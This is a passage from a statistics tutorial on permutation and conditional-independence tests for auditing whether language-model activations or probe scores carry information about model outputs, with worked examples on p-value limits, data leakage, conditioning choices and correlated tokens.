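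The error is negligible for a single test at the 5% level with 1,000 shuffles, but it becomes serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none of which differs between two groups of patients. With 1,000 shuffles per gene, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can make those p-values nonzero. An auditor who tests 30,000 features of a language model would face the same problem.

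Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes an objection by Pesarin and Salmaso to the added 1. If T and Y are dependent, they argue, the real value does not come from the same distribution as the shuffled values and should not be pooled with them. That is true, but the false-positive rate concerns only the case in which T and Y are independent, and there the pooling is correct. When T and Y are dependent, pooling raises the p-value slightly and so reduces the test's power a little.

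The formula also gives a slightly larger p-value than it should when shuffles can repeat, since some may reproduce the original data. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the real value, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. For 200 prompts the difference is far too small to matter.

With B shuffles, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(B + 1), so 200 shuffles cannot give less than 1/201 = 0.00498, even if T determines Y completely. For example, in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) labelled 636 short sentences with a score from −5 (despair, self-blame) to 5 (peace, compassion) and with one of seven ordered tiers. Probes then predicted the labels from five representations (the outputs of four sentence-embedding models and one layer of a language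 model). With 200 shuffles, all five representations got a p-value of 0.00498 for both the score and the tier, because no shuffle did as well as the real labels in any of the ten tests. The p-values were identical even though the representations differed considerably, with probes explaining between 63% and 79% of the variance in the scores.

The test is valid even with few shuffles, but the p-value is noisier and cannot get as small. If the p-value from all possible shuffles were 0.05, the p-value from 999 random shuffles would typically be off by about 0.007, and from 9,999 by about 0.002. For a single test, 999 shuffles seems a sensible default. An auditor who tests many units needs more shuffles so that smaller p-values are possible.

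### Refitting the probe or shuffling held-out pairs

When the statistic is a probe's score, the auditor has to decide whether to retrain the probe for each permutation. Both choices can give a valid test, but they differ in what they test and how much computation they require.

To refit, the auditor shuffles the labels of all the examples, trains a new probe on the shuffled training set and scores it on the shuffled test set, repeating these steps for each shuffle. Golland and Fischl proposed permutation tests of this general kind for classifiers of medical scans, measuring performance on examples kept out of training. The software library scikit-learn has a function for the test, which its *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score* demonstrates with 1,000 shuffles. Ojala and Garriga (2010) write in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* that the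 test assesses whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data. In an audit, finding such structure means that the training procedure produces a probe that scores higher with the real pairing of representations and labels than with random pairings.

Refitting uses every example for both training and testing if the auditor averages over several splits, but it requires a lot of compute. Zhao averaged each score over 20 splits into training and test sets, so 200 shuffles plus the real data required 4,020 probes per representation and target, or about 40,000 in all. That is feasible for linear probes on 636 sentences. With a neural critic that takes two minutes to train, 999 refits would take 33 hours for a single representation.

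Alternatively, the auditor can fit the probe once, on one part of the data, and freeze it. The auditor runs it on the held-out examples, then repeatedly shuffles only the held-out labels against the probe's outputs and recomputes the score each time. Because the frozen probe is a fixed function, the proof above applies to the held-out pairs. Each shuffle only requires comparing the same outputs with the reordered labels, so even 100,000 shuffles of a few hundred examples take little time.

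Held-out shuffling tests only whether this particular probe's outputs are related to Y. A positive result still shows that T and Y are dependent, because the probe cannot add information about Y that T lacks (the data-processing inequality). A negative result may mean only that this probe, trained on this part of the data, learned nothing useful.

Held-out shuffling also has less power, because the test leaves out the training examples. In the running example, the real number of yeses lies 4.2 standard deviations from the shuffled average when the test uses all 200 prompts. If the auditor trains on half the prompts and tests on the other half, and the split stays 65–35, the distance falls to 3.0. With tens of thousands of prompts, this loss hardly matters, and held-out shuffling is probably the better choice. With a few hundred prompts and a linear probe, refitting is computationally practical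 and makes better use of the data.

### Mistakes that invalidate the test

Most mistakes come from letting the real labels influence a step that the shuffles do not repeat. Suppose an auditor looks at 20 features that are unrelated to the answer and to one another, picks the one with the highest estimate, and runs the permutation test on that feature alone. In a sample like the one in the running example, the test then gives a false positive about half the time, instead of the nominal 5%. The auditor can fix this by repeating the selection within every shuffle or by selecting the feature on separate data. The same applies to choosing the layer, the number of bins, the strength of the probe's regularisation and when to stop training.

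Zhao took the language-model representation from layer 24 because a preliminary sweep over layers showed that it best reflected the annotated structure. For each shuffle, Zhao's procedure permutes the labels, retrains the probes on the same splits and averages their scores, but it does not repeat the sweep, so the p-value for that layer does not account for the selection. With 78% of the variance explained, the conclusion would very likely hold if the sweep were repeated for each shuffle, but a weak effect might not. Zhao did not use this sweep for the four sentence-embedding models.

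Leaked test data affects the two versions differently, and it invalidates the test with held-out shuffling. In the worst case, the auditor tests a flexible probe on the examples it was trained on. The probe has memorised the real labels, so its accuracy is 100% on the real pairs and around 50% on the shuffled ones, and the p-value is 0.001 even if T is random noise.

When the probe is refit on each shuffle, held-out scoring matters more for power than for validity. A leak that recurs identically in every shuffle raises the real and shuffled scores alike, so the test remains valid, though the score itself becomes misleading. The test would also be valid with training-set accuracy as the statistic. But a linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 200 prompts perfectly, so every shuffle would tie with the real data and the p-value would be 1.

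In both versions, the activations can be rescaled or reduced in dimension based on the test examples without affecting validity, as long as this preprocessing does not use the labels. This is because the test holds all the T values fixed.

A subtler mistake is to put more effort into fitting the real data than the shuffles. If the auditor trains the probe on the real data from five random starting points and keeps the best, but trains it on each shuffle from only one, the real score tends to be higher even when there is no dependence. Trying several splits into training and held-out examples and reporting the one with the lowest p-value also favors the real data.

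### Subtracting the shuffled mean

The shuffled values can also correct the estimate for bias. The auditor subtracts their average from the real estimate:

I(corrected) = I(real) − average of I(shuffled)

In the running example, subtracting the shuffled average gives 0.066 − 0.0036 = 0.062 bits, the same as the Miller–Madow correction. It works better than Miller–Madow when the bias is large. For an unrelated feature in 50 bins, Miller–Madow leaves about 0.06 bits of bias, whereas subtracting the shuffled average of about 0.22 bits leaves none on average.

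Subtracting the shuffled average corrects the estimate when T and Y are independent, because the shuffled average measures the estimator's bias in that case. The bias is different when T and Y are dependent. Suppose a feature in 50 bins determines the answer completely, so that the true mutual information is 1 bit. Every bin then contains only yeses or only noes, and the plug-in estimate from 200 prompts is 1 bit, which is correct. Subtracting the shuffled average lowers it to 0.78 bits, even though the estimate had no bias to remove.

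The same thing can happen with less extreme data. In Tai's test on artificial examples with a true mutual information of 1.53 nats, MINE gave 1.76 on the real pairs and 0.38 on the shuffled ones. Subtracting the shuffled estimate gives 1.38, so an estimate that was 0.23 too high becomes 0.15 too low.

Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation*, use this correction to measure how much a server can learn about a client's secret quantum problem from the number of rounds the client requests. They subtract the mean of 200 shuffles from the plug-in estimate, and call this "a heuristic correction, not an unbiased estimator under dependence", so they also report a lower bound from held-out data, the kind a probe provides. In their main experiment the corrected estimate is 1.24 bits and the held-out bound is 1.10 bits, out of a possible 3.32, and this close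 agreement makes both numbers more credible.

A corrected estimate can be negative, although mutual information cannot. One of Mohamed and Al-Kuwari's configurations gives −0.002 bits, with a p-value of 0.50. In the running example, about two-thirds of shuffled estimates lie below their average, so about two-thirds of unrelated features would get a negative corrected estimate. The auditor should report negative values as they are, since rounding them up to zero would bias any average over features upward.

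### The p-value is not the size of the dependence

A p-value reflects both the strength of the dependence and the number of examples. A 55–45 split gives about 0.007 bits whatever the sample size. On 200 prompts its p-value is about 0.20. On 2,000 prompts, fewer than one shuffle in 100,000 would reach 0.007 bits, so a test with 999 shuffles would almost certainly give a p-value of 0.001, the same as for the 65–35 split on 200 prompts. With 100,000 prompts, even a 51–49 split would give 0.001, although it amounts to only 0.0003 bits and raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 51%. scikit-learn's documentation warns that the test can produce low p-values even when the structure in the data is weak.

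Equal p-values do not show that two dependences are equally strong. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari found significant leakage in 12 of 14 configurations, ranging from 0.14 to 1.68 bits, but with 200 shuffles all 12 have p-values at or near the minimum possible, 0.005. Ranking a network's layers by p-value would therefore order them largely by chance once several had reached the minimum.

A p-value of 0.001 means that if T and Y were independent, a result at least as extreme as the one observed would have a 0.1% probability. It is not the probability that T and Y are independent given the result, which also depends on how plausible dependence was before the test.

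To show how large a dependence is, the auditor needs the estimate in bits and its uncertainty. The shuffles cannot provide that uncertainty, because they show how the estimate varies when there is no dependence. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari use a bootstrap instead. They draw sessions at random from the real data, keeping each round count paired with its secret, and recompute the corrected estimate on each new sample. In their main experiment, this gives 1.24 ± 0.04 bits. A report should give the number of examples, the number of shuffles and the shuffled average alongside the interval, so that readers can tell a strong dependence from a weak one detected in a large sample.

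## Testing for information beyond what is already known

The running example has so far ignored what each prompt is about. Suppose 100 of the 200 prompts belong to topic A and 100 to topic B, and the counts are as follows:

| | Answer yes | Answer no | Total | Share yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A, feature on | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| Topic A, feature off | 15 | 5 | 20 | 75% |
| Topic B, feature on | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
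| Topic B, feature off | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |

Combining the two topics gives the earlier table, with 65 yeses out of 100 when the feature is on and 35 when it is off. The plain permutation test therefore still gives a p-value of about 0.001. But within each topic, the share of yeses is the same whether the feature is on or off, so someone who knows the topic learns nothing more from the feature.

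The conditional mutual information confirms this. Once the topic is known, the uncertainty about the answer is the entropy of a 75–25 split, 0.811 bits. Once both the topic and the feature are known, it is still 0.811 bits:

I(T;Y|Z) = 0.811 − 0.811 = 0

The topic alone carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about the answer. The feature carries 0.066 bits only because it is active mostly in topic A.

To test the conditional question, the auditor shuffles the feature values separately among the prompts of topic A and those of topic B. The real estimate of I(T;Y|Z) is zero, and an estimate from counts cannot be negative, so every shuffle matches or exceeds the real value. With 999 shuffles, p = (1 + 999)/(1 + 999) = 1.

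The plain test correctly rejected independence between T and Y. But an ordinary shuffle breaks the feature's link to the topic as well as its link to the answer. Afterward, the feature is on for about half the prompts in each topic, and the number of yeses with the feature on averages 50. Shuffling within topics keeps the feature on for 80 prompts in topic A and 20 in topic B. The number of yeses with the feature on then averages 65, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the real data also have 65.

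*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that T and Y can be strongly related merely because both depend on Z, and that uniformly shuffled data may then look very different from the real data even when T adds no information about Y beyond Z. Switching the statistic to I(T;Y|Z) while still shuffling across topics does not restore the guarantee, because the shuffling still breaks the link between the feature and the topic.

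### Shuffling within groups

When Z takes a few values that recur, the auditor can use the basic algorithm but shuffle T only among examples with the same value of Z.

If T and Y are independent given Z, every ordering of the T values within a group is equally likely, whatever the answers are, so the real data are one more random ordering, as in the proof for the plain test. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this controls the false-positive rate when the examples are independent, for any statistic fixed in advance. The result holds for any relationship between T and Z, so the auditor doesn't need to model how the feature depends on the topic.

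Conditioning on groups increases the estimate's bias, because each group's table adds its own bias. With G groups, the plug-in estimate of I(T;Y|Z) is too high by about G(R − 1)(C − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits when T adds no information about Y beyond Z. In the running example, using two topics doubles the bias from 0.0036 to 0.0072 bits. Estimates from the within-group shuffles have the same bias.

The choice of statistic affects the test's power. Suppose the feature did add information, so that in topic A the model says yes to 80% of prompts with the feature on and 55% with it off, and in topic B to 45% and 20%. The estimate of I(T;Y|Z) is then 0.035 bits, and about 0.9% of within-topic shuffles reach it. A simpler statistic is the total number of yeses with the feature on, which is 73, compared with an average of 65 across shuffles. Only about 0.2% of shuffles are that far from the average in either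 direction. The count does better here because the feature raises the share of yeses in both topics. It would miss a feature that raises the share in one topic and lowers it in the other, which the conditional estimate would detect.

The test needs repeated values of Z. A prompt that is alone in its group has nothing to swap with, and a group in which all prompts have the same feature value or the same answer also contributes nothing. Suppose each value of Z occurs exactly twice among 200 prompts, and the feature is related to the answer within every pair as in the original 65–35 split. A pair is informative only if its two prompts differ in both feature and answer, and we can expect about 27 of the 100 pairs to do so. The result would typically lie 2.9 standard deviations from the shuffled average, compared with 4.2 when all 200 prompts can swap freely.

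Adding conditioning variables soon leaves few examples that share a value of Z. Ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 groups. If 200 prompts fall into them evenly at random, about 165 prompts will be alone in their group. If every prompt has its own value of Z, the only permitted shuffle is the original order and p is always 1. The test is still valid, but it can never detect anything, so an auditor should report how many examples shared a value of Z with at least one other.

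### The limit for continuous conditioning variables

Two prompts may have the same length in words, but they almost never have the same readability score or embedding (a vector that represents a text). Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that testing conditional independence given such variables requires further assumptions. Suppose Z is continuous, and a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which T and Y are independent given Z. Then its power is at most 5% against every distribution in which they are dependent given Z, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

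Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof of a version by Kim and colleagues. They start with any distribution P in which T and Y are dependent given Z, draw a very large number M of examples from it, and treat this list as a population. Since Z is continuous, no two examples share a value of Z, so within the list Z determines both T and Y. T and Y are therefore independent given Z within the list, and a valid test may reject at most 5% of the time on samples from it.

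Now draw n examples from the list, with replacement. This sample looks exactly like n fresh draws from P unless the same example comes up twice, which has a probability of at most n(n − 1)/(2M). The test's power against P is therefore at most

0.05 + n(n − 1)/(2M)

With 200 prompts and a list of a billion entries, the second term is 0.00002. We can make this term as small as we like by increasing M, so the power cannot exceed 5%.

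The proof works because no finite sample can rule out that the distant decimal places of Z encode T and Y. Text is discrete, but an auditor faces almost the same difficulty when nearly every prompt is unique. A useful test has to exclude some of these possibilities by assumption, and the methods below differ in what they assume.

### Shuffling among similar examples

If the auditor assumes that examples with nearly equal Z have nearly the same distribution of T, they can divide Z into narrow intervals and shuffle within each one. This is only approximately valid, because independence given the exact value of Z does not imply independence within an interval. Berrett and colleagues point out that the test therefore loses its guarantee on false positives.

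Suppose we rescale prompt length to run evenly from 0 to 1, and at length z the feature is on with probability z and the model independently says yes with probability z. Once the length is known, the feature gives no further information about the answer. But if we divide the prompts into only two groups, short and long, then within each group the feature is on more often and the model says yes more often for longer prompts. With 200 prompts, a 5% test based on the number of yeses with the feature on then gives a false positive about 35% of the time. With ten groups, the rate falls to about 5%.

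With the same ten groups but 100,000 prompts, the false-positive rate rises to about 30%, because with a large sample the test can detect the slight dependence that remains within each group. So the groups have to become narrower as the sample grows.

Angelopoulos and colleagues put a bound on the error. Let h be the width of the widest group, and suppose the distribution of T changes by at most L per unit of Z, measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The false-positive rate is then at most

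α + L h √(2n)

For 200 prompts and L = 1, the extra term is 20h. Keeping it to at most 0.05 would require groups no wider than 0.0025, which means at least 400 groups and almost nothing to shuffle within them. The bound covers the worst-case distribution and statistic, so it is a poor guide to how many groups an ordinary audit needs, but it does show that the width must shrink faster than 1/√n.

Instead of using fixed groups, the auditor can find, for each example, the k examples closest to it in Z and give it the T value of one of them, using each value only once where possible. This avoids arbitrary boundaries, such as one between prompts of 499 and 501 words. But neighbourhoods can overlap without being identical. Prompt 1 may be close enough to prompt 2 to swap values, and prompt 2 to prompt 3, while prompts 1 and 3 are too far apart. The permitted shuffles then do not form a mathematical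 group, so the exact proof no longer applies, even if T has the same distribution throughout each neighbourhood. Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing the width of the intervals. A large k leaves some of the link between Z and T unaccounted for, while a small k produces copies so similar to the original that the test has little power.

Both versions need a meaningful distance in Z, so they have the same trouble with many dimensions as KSG.

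### Redrawing T from a model

Candès and colleagues proposed a different approach, the conditional randomization test. It doesn't shuffle anything. The auditor needs a model Q(t|z) of how T is distributed for each value of Z, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a statistic without looking at T, and compute it on the real data.
2. For each example, draw a new value of T from Q(t|z), using that example's own z. Leave Y and Z in place.
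3. Recompute the statistic on the redrawn data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compute the p-value as in a permutation test.

In the running example, Q would turn the feature on with probability 0.8 for each prompt in topic A and 0.2 for each prompt in topic B. If Q is correct and T and Y are independent given Z, the real column of T values is one more draw from Q. The test is then exactly valid, even if Z is continuous and no value recurs. The test assumes nothing about how Y depends on Z, so the only difficulty is modelling T given Z.

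This method suits cases where pairs of T and Z are easy to collect and Y is hard to collect. Berrett and colleagues give the example of genetics, where genomes are plentiful but researchers may have to collect the disease status themselves. Similarly, if Y in an audit is a label that people have to assign, the auditor can run the network on many unlabelled prompts and fit the model of T on those. A single feature that is zero on most prompts needs one model for whether it is active and another for how strongly. A vector of 4,096 activations is much harder to model, so it is probably better to first reduce it to the score of a probe trained on separate data.

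*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) replaces the hand-built model with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts distributions for tabular data without being retrained for each task. One TabPFN model predicts Y from all the feature columns, and a second predicts the column under test from the others. The statistic is the average log-probability that the first model assigns to the true Y on held-out rows. Salem redraws the column 1,000 times and recomputes the statistic each time, keeping the first model fixed.

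Salem tested this on eleven kinds of artificial data, five times each, at a threshold of 5%. The highest false-positive rate was 10%, on data with two strongly correlated columns, and Salem suggests that an imperfect model of the redrawn column may be responsible. The evidence for that is weak, because the 10% comes from 2 false positives in 20 tests, and a perfectly calibrated test would produce 2 or more about a quarter of the time. Across all the artificial data, roughly 8 of 280 tests on irrelevant columns were false positives. The method found the relevant columns every time on eight of the eleven kinds of data. These results come from small tables of numbers and may not carry over to activations.

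### Shuffling with unequal odds

Berrett and colleagues combine the two ideas in the conditional permutation test. It uses a model of T given Z, as the conditional randomization test does, but only reorders the T values that actually occurred. The orderings are not equally likely. Each gets a probability proportional to

q(t₁|z₁) × q(t₂|z₂) × … × q(tₙ|zₙ)

where tᵢ is the value that the ordering assigns to example i, and q is the probability or density under the model. An ordering that puts "on" values mostly in topic A is therefore much more likely than one that spreads them evenly.

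There are far too many orderings to list, so the algorithm reaches a suitable one through repeated swaps. At each step it divides the examples into random pairs and decides for each pair whether to exchange the two T values. For examples i and j, the odds in favour of swapping are

q(tⱼ|zᵢ) q(tᵢ|zⱼ) / [q(tᵢ|zᵢ) q(tⱼ|zⱼ)]

If a topic A prompt has the feature off and a topic B prompt has it on, the odds of swapping are (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 16 to 1. If the topic A prompt has the feature on and the topic B prompt has it off, the odds are 16 to 1 against swapping. Two prompts from the same topic swap half the time, as in a shuffle within groups.

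Berrett and colleagues use 50 such steps per copy. To make the copies exchangeable with the real data, they first take 50 steps from the real ordering to a hidden intermediate one, then generate each copy with a separate run of 50 steps from there, so the real data and the copies are all the same number of steps from the intermediate ordering. The test is valid with any number of steps, but with too few, the copies resemble the real data so closely that the test has low power.

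Reusing the real values protects against one kind of modelling error. Suppose the auditor's model doubles the true odds that the feature is on, giving 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 in topic A, and 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 4 in topic B. The conditional randomization test would turn the feature on for about 122 prompts instead of 100. The conditional permutation test always turns it on for exactly 100, and the odds for the pair above are still 8 × 2 = 16 to 1, so the test remains exactly valid. More generally, the model only has to be right up to a factor that depends on t alone and another that depends on z alone.

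For other errors, Berrett and colleagues prove a bound that covers both tests:

false-positive rate ≤ α + d(Q*, Q)

Here Q* is the true distribution of the whole column of T values given Z, Q is the auditor's version of it, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The auditor must have chosen the model and the statistic independently of the T and Y values in the test. For the conditional randomization test, the bound is essentially tight because some statistic comes arbitrarily close to it when the number of copies is large. The worst case for the conditional permutation test is never worse than for the conditional randomization test, and is sometimes better.

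Small errors add up over the examples because the distance concerns the whole column. Suppose the model in the running example uses probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22 when the true values are 0.80 and 0.20. For 200 prompts, a standard inequality limits the distance to 0.35, so the theorem only guarantees a false-positive rate below 40%. The false-positive rate rises much less with a simple statistic, such as the number of yeses when the feature is on, for which a one-sided 5% conditional randomization test would give false positives about 7% of the time.

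If the model of T has k parameters and the auditor fits it on N unlabelled examples, the distance for n test prompts is of the order of √(nk/N). With 200 test prompts and 20 parameters, N should be much larger than 4,000 for the guarantee to be useful.

In simulations with 50 examples and 20 conditioning variables, Berrett and colleagues gave both tests a linear model of T when the true relationship was curved. Both produced too many false positives, but the conditional permutation test produced substantially fewer than the conditional randomization test. When the model had the right form and only its coefficients had to be estimated, the false positive rate was close to 5% once the unlabelled sample was larger than the test sample. The conditional permutation test had slightly less power.

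They also applied both tests to 7,346 bicycle rides in Washington to see whether the duration of a ride is related to the type of user once the route and time of day are known. They fitted the model of duration on 149,912 rides from other months. For user type, both tests gave p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 copies. For the date and the day of the week, the p-values were between 0.11 and 0.21.

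Some tests predict both T and Y from Z by regression, without using copies, and check whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Shah and Peters studied a general form of this approach, which is valid in large samples if the regressions approach the true conditional averages fast enough. The difficulty is then in estimating these two averages rather than the full distribution of T.

### Conditional probing

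Probes offer a way to estimate what T adds when T is a large vector. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline Z together with T, and another on Z with a vector of zeros in place of T. The second probe's score is then subtracted from the first's:

conditional probing score = score(Z and T) − score(Z and zeros)

If the score is the negative cross-entropy on held-out data, the result estimates conditional V-information, the usable-information counterpart of I(T;Y|Z). The usual shortcut is to score T and Z separately and subtract Z's score from T's. In the running example, this would give 0.066 − 0.189 = −0.12 bits, whereas the conditional score is correctly zero.

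Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. Their baseline was each model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. Earlier work had found that ELMo's first contextual layer contains more information about parts of speech than its second. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave the same ordering, with 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, half the gap. For grammatical relations between words, subtraction gave 0.99 and 0.81 bits, and conditional probing gave 1.00 and 0.87.

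The usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later of RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context remains accessible much deeper in the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the input layer did not change the pattern across layers. The choice of baseline therefore sometimes changes the conclusion about where a network represents something.

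A positive score does not by itself show that I(T;Y|Z) is above zero, because the probe may be unable to use information that Z contains. Let Z be the earlier neuron with the values −1, 0 and 1, and let T be its absolute value. T is a function of Z, so it adds no information, but a linear probe can read Y only from T. The conditional probing score is then 0.92 bits, while the conditional mutual information is zero. This score is reasonable for studying what a layer makes easy to read, but an auditor who used it to claim that T contains something new would be making a serious error.

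The score also needs a null distribution, which the shuffles above can supply. In the part-of-speech case, an auditor could freeze the probe and shuffle the held-out representations among occurrences of the same word. This tests the stricter claim because, if the word determines T, every such shuffle pairs each representation with the same value of T as before.

### Choosing the conditioning variable

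The results of these tests depend on Z, the information conditioned on, and some choices of Z determine the outcome before the audit begins.

If the test conditions on the whole input X, then I(T;Y|X) = 0 for any target Y, because a network without randomness computes T from X by a fixed rule and T is constant once X is known. Running each prompt many times does not help, because T is the same on every run even if the sampled answers vary, and shuffling identical values changes nothing. Likewise, I(T;Y|Z) = 0 if Z is the full activation vector of which T is one component, or any earlier layer that determines T. If the auditor records T partway through an answer, after the model has sampled some words at random, T can vary for a given prompt and the conditional test is meaningful again.

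A milder form of the problem occurs when Z nearly determines T. If the feature were on for 99 of 100 prompts in topic A and 1 of 100 in topic B, each topic would have only one exception to compare with the other 99 prompts. One of Salem's data sets has two columns, one a slightly noisy copy of the other, and a target that depends on the sine of the original. The test never detected the original column in five runs, although it was the only relevant one.

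Conditioning on a consequence of T and Y has the opposite effect, because it can create a dependence where none existed. Suppose 200 prompts divide equally among the four combinations of feature and answer, 50 in each, so that T and Y are independent. A filter flags every case in which the feature is on or the answer is yes. Among the 150 flagged cases, those with the feature off all have the answer yes, while those with the feature on are split evenly. Among the unflagged cases the feature is always off and the answer always no. Conditioning on the flag gives

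I(T;Y|Z) = 0.75 × (0.918 − 0.667) = 0.19 bits

from variables that have nothing to do with each other. Discarding the unflagged cases before the analysis would produce the same dependence without any Z appearing in the formula. An auditor who keeps only complete answers, or only those that a rater approved, may do this unintentionally.

Conditioning on Z can also mislead when Z lies on the path from T to Y. If T affects the answer only through a later layer, conditioning on that layer's activations makes the association vanish, even though T matters. To estimate a causal influence, Chen, Minorics and Janzing (2022), in *Correcting Confounding via Random Selection of Background Variables*, require that the background variables not be effects of the target and that the suspected cause not influence them, which excludes both mistakes. For an audit, this suggests choosing Z from properties fixed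 before the network runs, such as topic, template and prompt length, and avoiding answer length, refusal flags and later activations.

Those properties can still be too crude. A label such as "medicine" may cover both dosage questions and requests for general advice. If the feature and the answer both differ between the two, shuffling within the label will produce a false positive for the same reason that wide length groups do. An auditor can therefore claim only that T adds information beyond the particular Z used, and should state what that Z was.

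### Tests for text and embeddings

An auditor who wants to hold the entire content of a text fixed can't rely on labels, which are too crude, or on matching identical texts, because no text recurs. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, instead convert texts to embeddings and apply an existing conditional test to the embeddings. In their application, T is a summary of a speech, Z is the speech and Y is the speaker's party group or gender. They define bias as information about Y that the summary contains beyond what is in the speech.

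A poor embedding of the summary can hide a dependence and so reduce the test's power, but it does not cause false positives if the researchers learned it on separate data. The test's validity depends on the embedding of the speech, which must keep either all the speech's information about Y or all its information about the embedded summary. Otherwise, the information it drops acts as an uncontrolled confounder.

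Simnacher and colleagues use a test based on averages, the projected covariance measure, to check whether T improves the prediction of Y's average once Z is known. The embedding of Z then only has to preserve the average of Y given the speech. For a yes-or-no target, that average is the probability of yes, so preserving it preserves Y's whole distribution given the speech. They do not expect a learned embedding to meet this condition exactly, but the remaining error needs to be small compared with 1/√n, since a fixed error shifts the test statistic by an amount that grows with √n. They recommend joining several embeddings of Z to reduce the error, and checking the false-positive rate beforehand on partly simulated data that use the real texts. In their simulations, embeddings that kept the necessary information gave the correct false-positive rate for categorical targets at every sample size.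 With other embeddings, the inflation of that rate ranged from negligible to a steep rise as the sample grew.

On speeches from the German Parliament, they found that the summaries of two language models contained information about the speaker's party group and gender beyond what was in the speech, whichever embeddings they used. They show that a summary cannot add such information if the model's training data are independent of the tested speeches and speakers, because the summary depends only on the speech, the training data and random sampling. The extra information must therefore come from training, for example because the model has memorised speeches by the same person.

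A nearest-neighbour predictor illustrates this. When its training data did not include the test examples, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as it should. When the training data did include them, the test detected the memorisation, and did so more often when the predictor averaged over fewer neighbours.

Memorisation is a plausible explanation for the parliamentary result, since web-scale German training data probably include the parliamentary record. But a summary can also make a speaker's party easier to recognise by removing everything else, and this could look like new information in a test that represents the speech only by an embedding. Agreement among several embeddings makes that less likely but does not rule it out, because they may all lose the same details.

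An auditor who conditions on an embedding of the prompt has even more reason for caution. An activation T recorded before the model starts its answer is a function of the prompt, so T adds no information about Y once the exact prompt is known, unless the network memorised something about the tested examples and their labels. A significant result therefore most likely means that T contains information about Y that the embedding lost. This may be useful to know if the embedding represents what another system or a human reviewer would see, but it isn't evidence that T contains information beyond the prompt.

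## When the examples are not independent of one another

The proof that shuffling is valid assumes exchangeable examples, but auditors often collect data that break this assumption. For example, they take activations at hundreds of token positions (a token is a word or part of a word) from one prompt, dozens of prompts from one template, thousands of steps from one episode of a game, or a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from one training run. Examples from the same source tend to be alike. An ordinary free shuffle, which lets any value move to any example, removes this likeness, so the shuffled copies no longer show what chance would produce in the real data.

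### Tokens from the same prompt

Suppose an auditor records a feature at 100 positions in each of 20 prompts, which gives 2,000 rows. The target is the model's final answer, so it is the same at every position in a prompt. The answer is yes for ten prompts and no for the other ten. The feature is unrelated to the answer but depends on the prompt's subject. It is on at 70 positions in each of ten prompts and at 30 positions in each of the other ten.

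If the yes prompts happen to include six of the ten prompts in which the feature is frequent, the feature is on at 540 of the 1,000 yes positions and 460 of the 1,000 no positions. A free shuffle reassigns the 2,000 answers one by one, so the number of yes positions where the feature is on averages 500, with a standard deviation of 11. The observed 540 is 3.6 standard deviations away, and the p-value is about 0.0004. Any split of the ten frequent prompts other than five yes and five no gives a false positive, and such splits occur 66% of the time.

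The valid test shuffles the 20 answers among the prompts and keeps each prompt's 100 positions together. The count still averages 500, but its standard deviation is now 46, and the p-value for 540 is 0.66. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the yes prompts included at least eight, or at most two, of the ten prompts in which the feature is frequent.

Free shuffling also underestimates the bias in the estimated mutual information. The estimate averages 0.0004 bits over free shuffles and 0.006 bits over shuffles of whole prompts, so subtracting the free-shuffle average would leave nearly all of the bias.

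A standard formula from survey sampling gives the size of the problem. With m positions per prompt, the variance of the count is larger than under free shuffling by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the feature's variance that lies between prompts. Here ρ is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 and the factor is 16.8, so the 2,000 positions are worth about 119 independent ones. Recording 1,000 positions per prompt instead of 100 would raise this only to 124. Doubling the number of prompts would double it.

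If a flexible probe is trained on whole activation vectors and the auditor divides each prompt's positions between the training and test sets, the probe can learn to identify which of the 20 prompts a vector came from and output that prompt's answer. It may then score close to 100% on the held-out positions, compared with about 50% after free shuffling, even if nothing it learned would apply to a new prompt. Refitting the probe on answers shuffled by prompt makes the test valid again but, as with the memorising probes described earlier, leaves it almost no power. The auditor therefore has to split the data by prompt as well, so that no prompt appears in both sets.

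Free shuffling produces many more false positives when the representation and the target both differ from prompt to prompt. It does much less harm when the target varies only within prompts. If exactly half the positions in each of the 20 prompts have the label, and positions within a prompt are otherwise unrelated, a free shuffle at a 5% threshold gives false positives about 3% of the time.

### Unrelated series that drift

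Steps of an episode and checkpoints of a training run also have an order, and values that are close in time tend to be alike. For example, two unconnected series of on-or-off values might each be on with probability 0.5 in the first half of a recording and 0.1 in the second half. The two are independent at any given moment. Over the whole recording, each is on 30% of the time, so if the pooled values were independent, both would be on 9% of the time. Instead, both are on 13% of the time (the average of 25% and 1%), and the mutual information of the pooled data is 0.025 bits.

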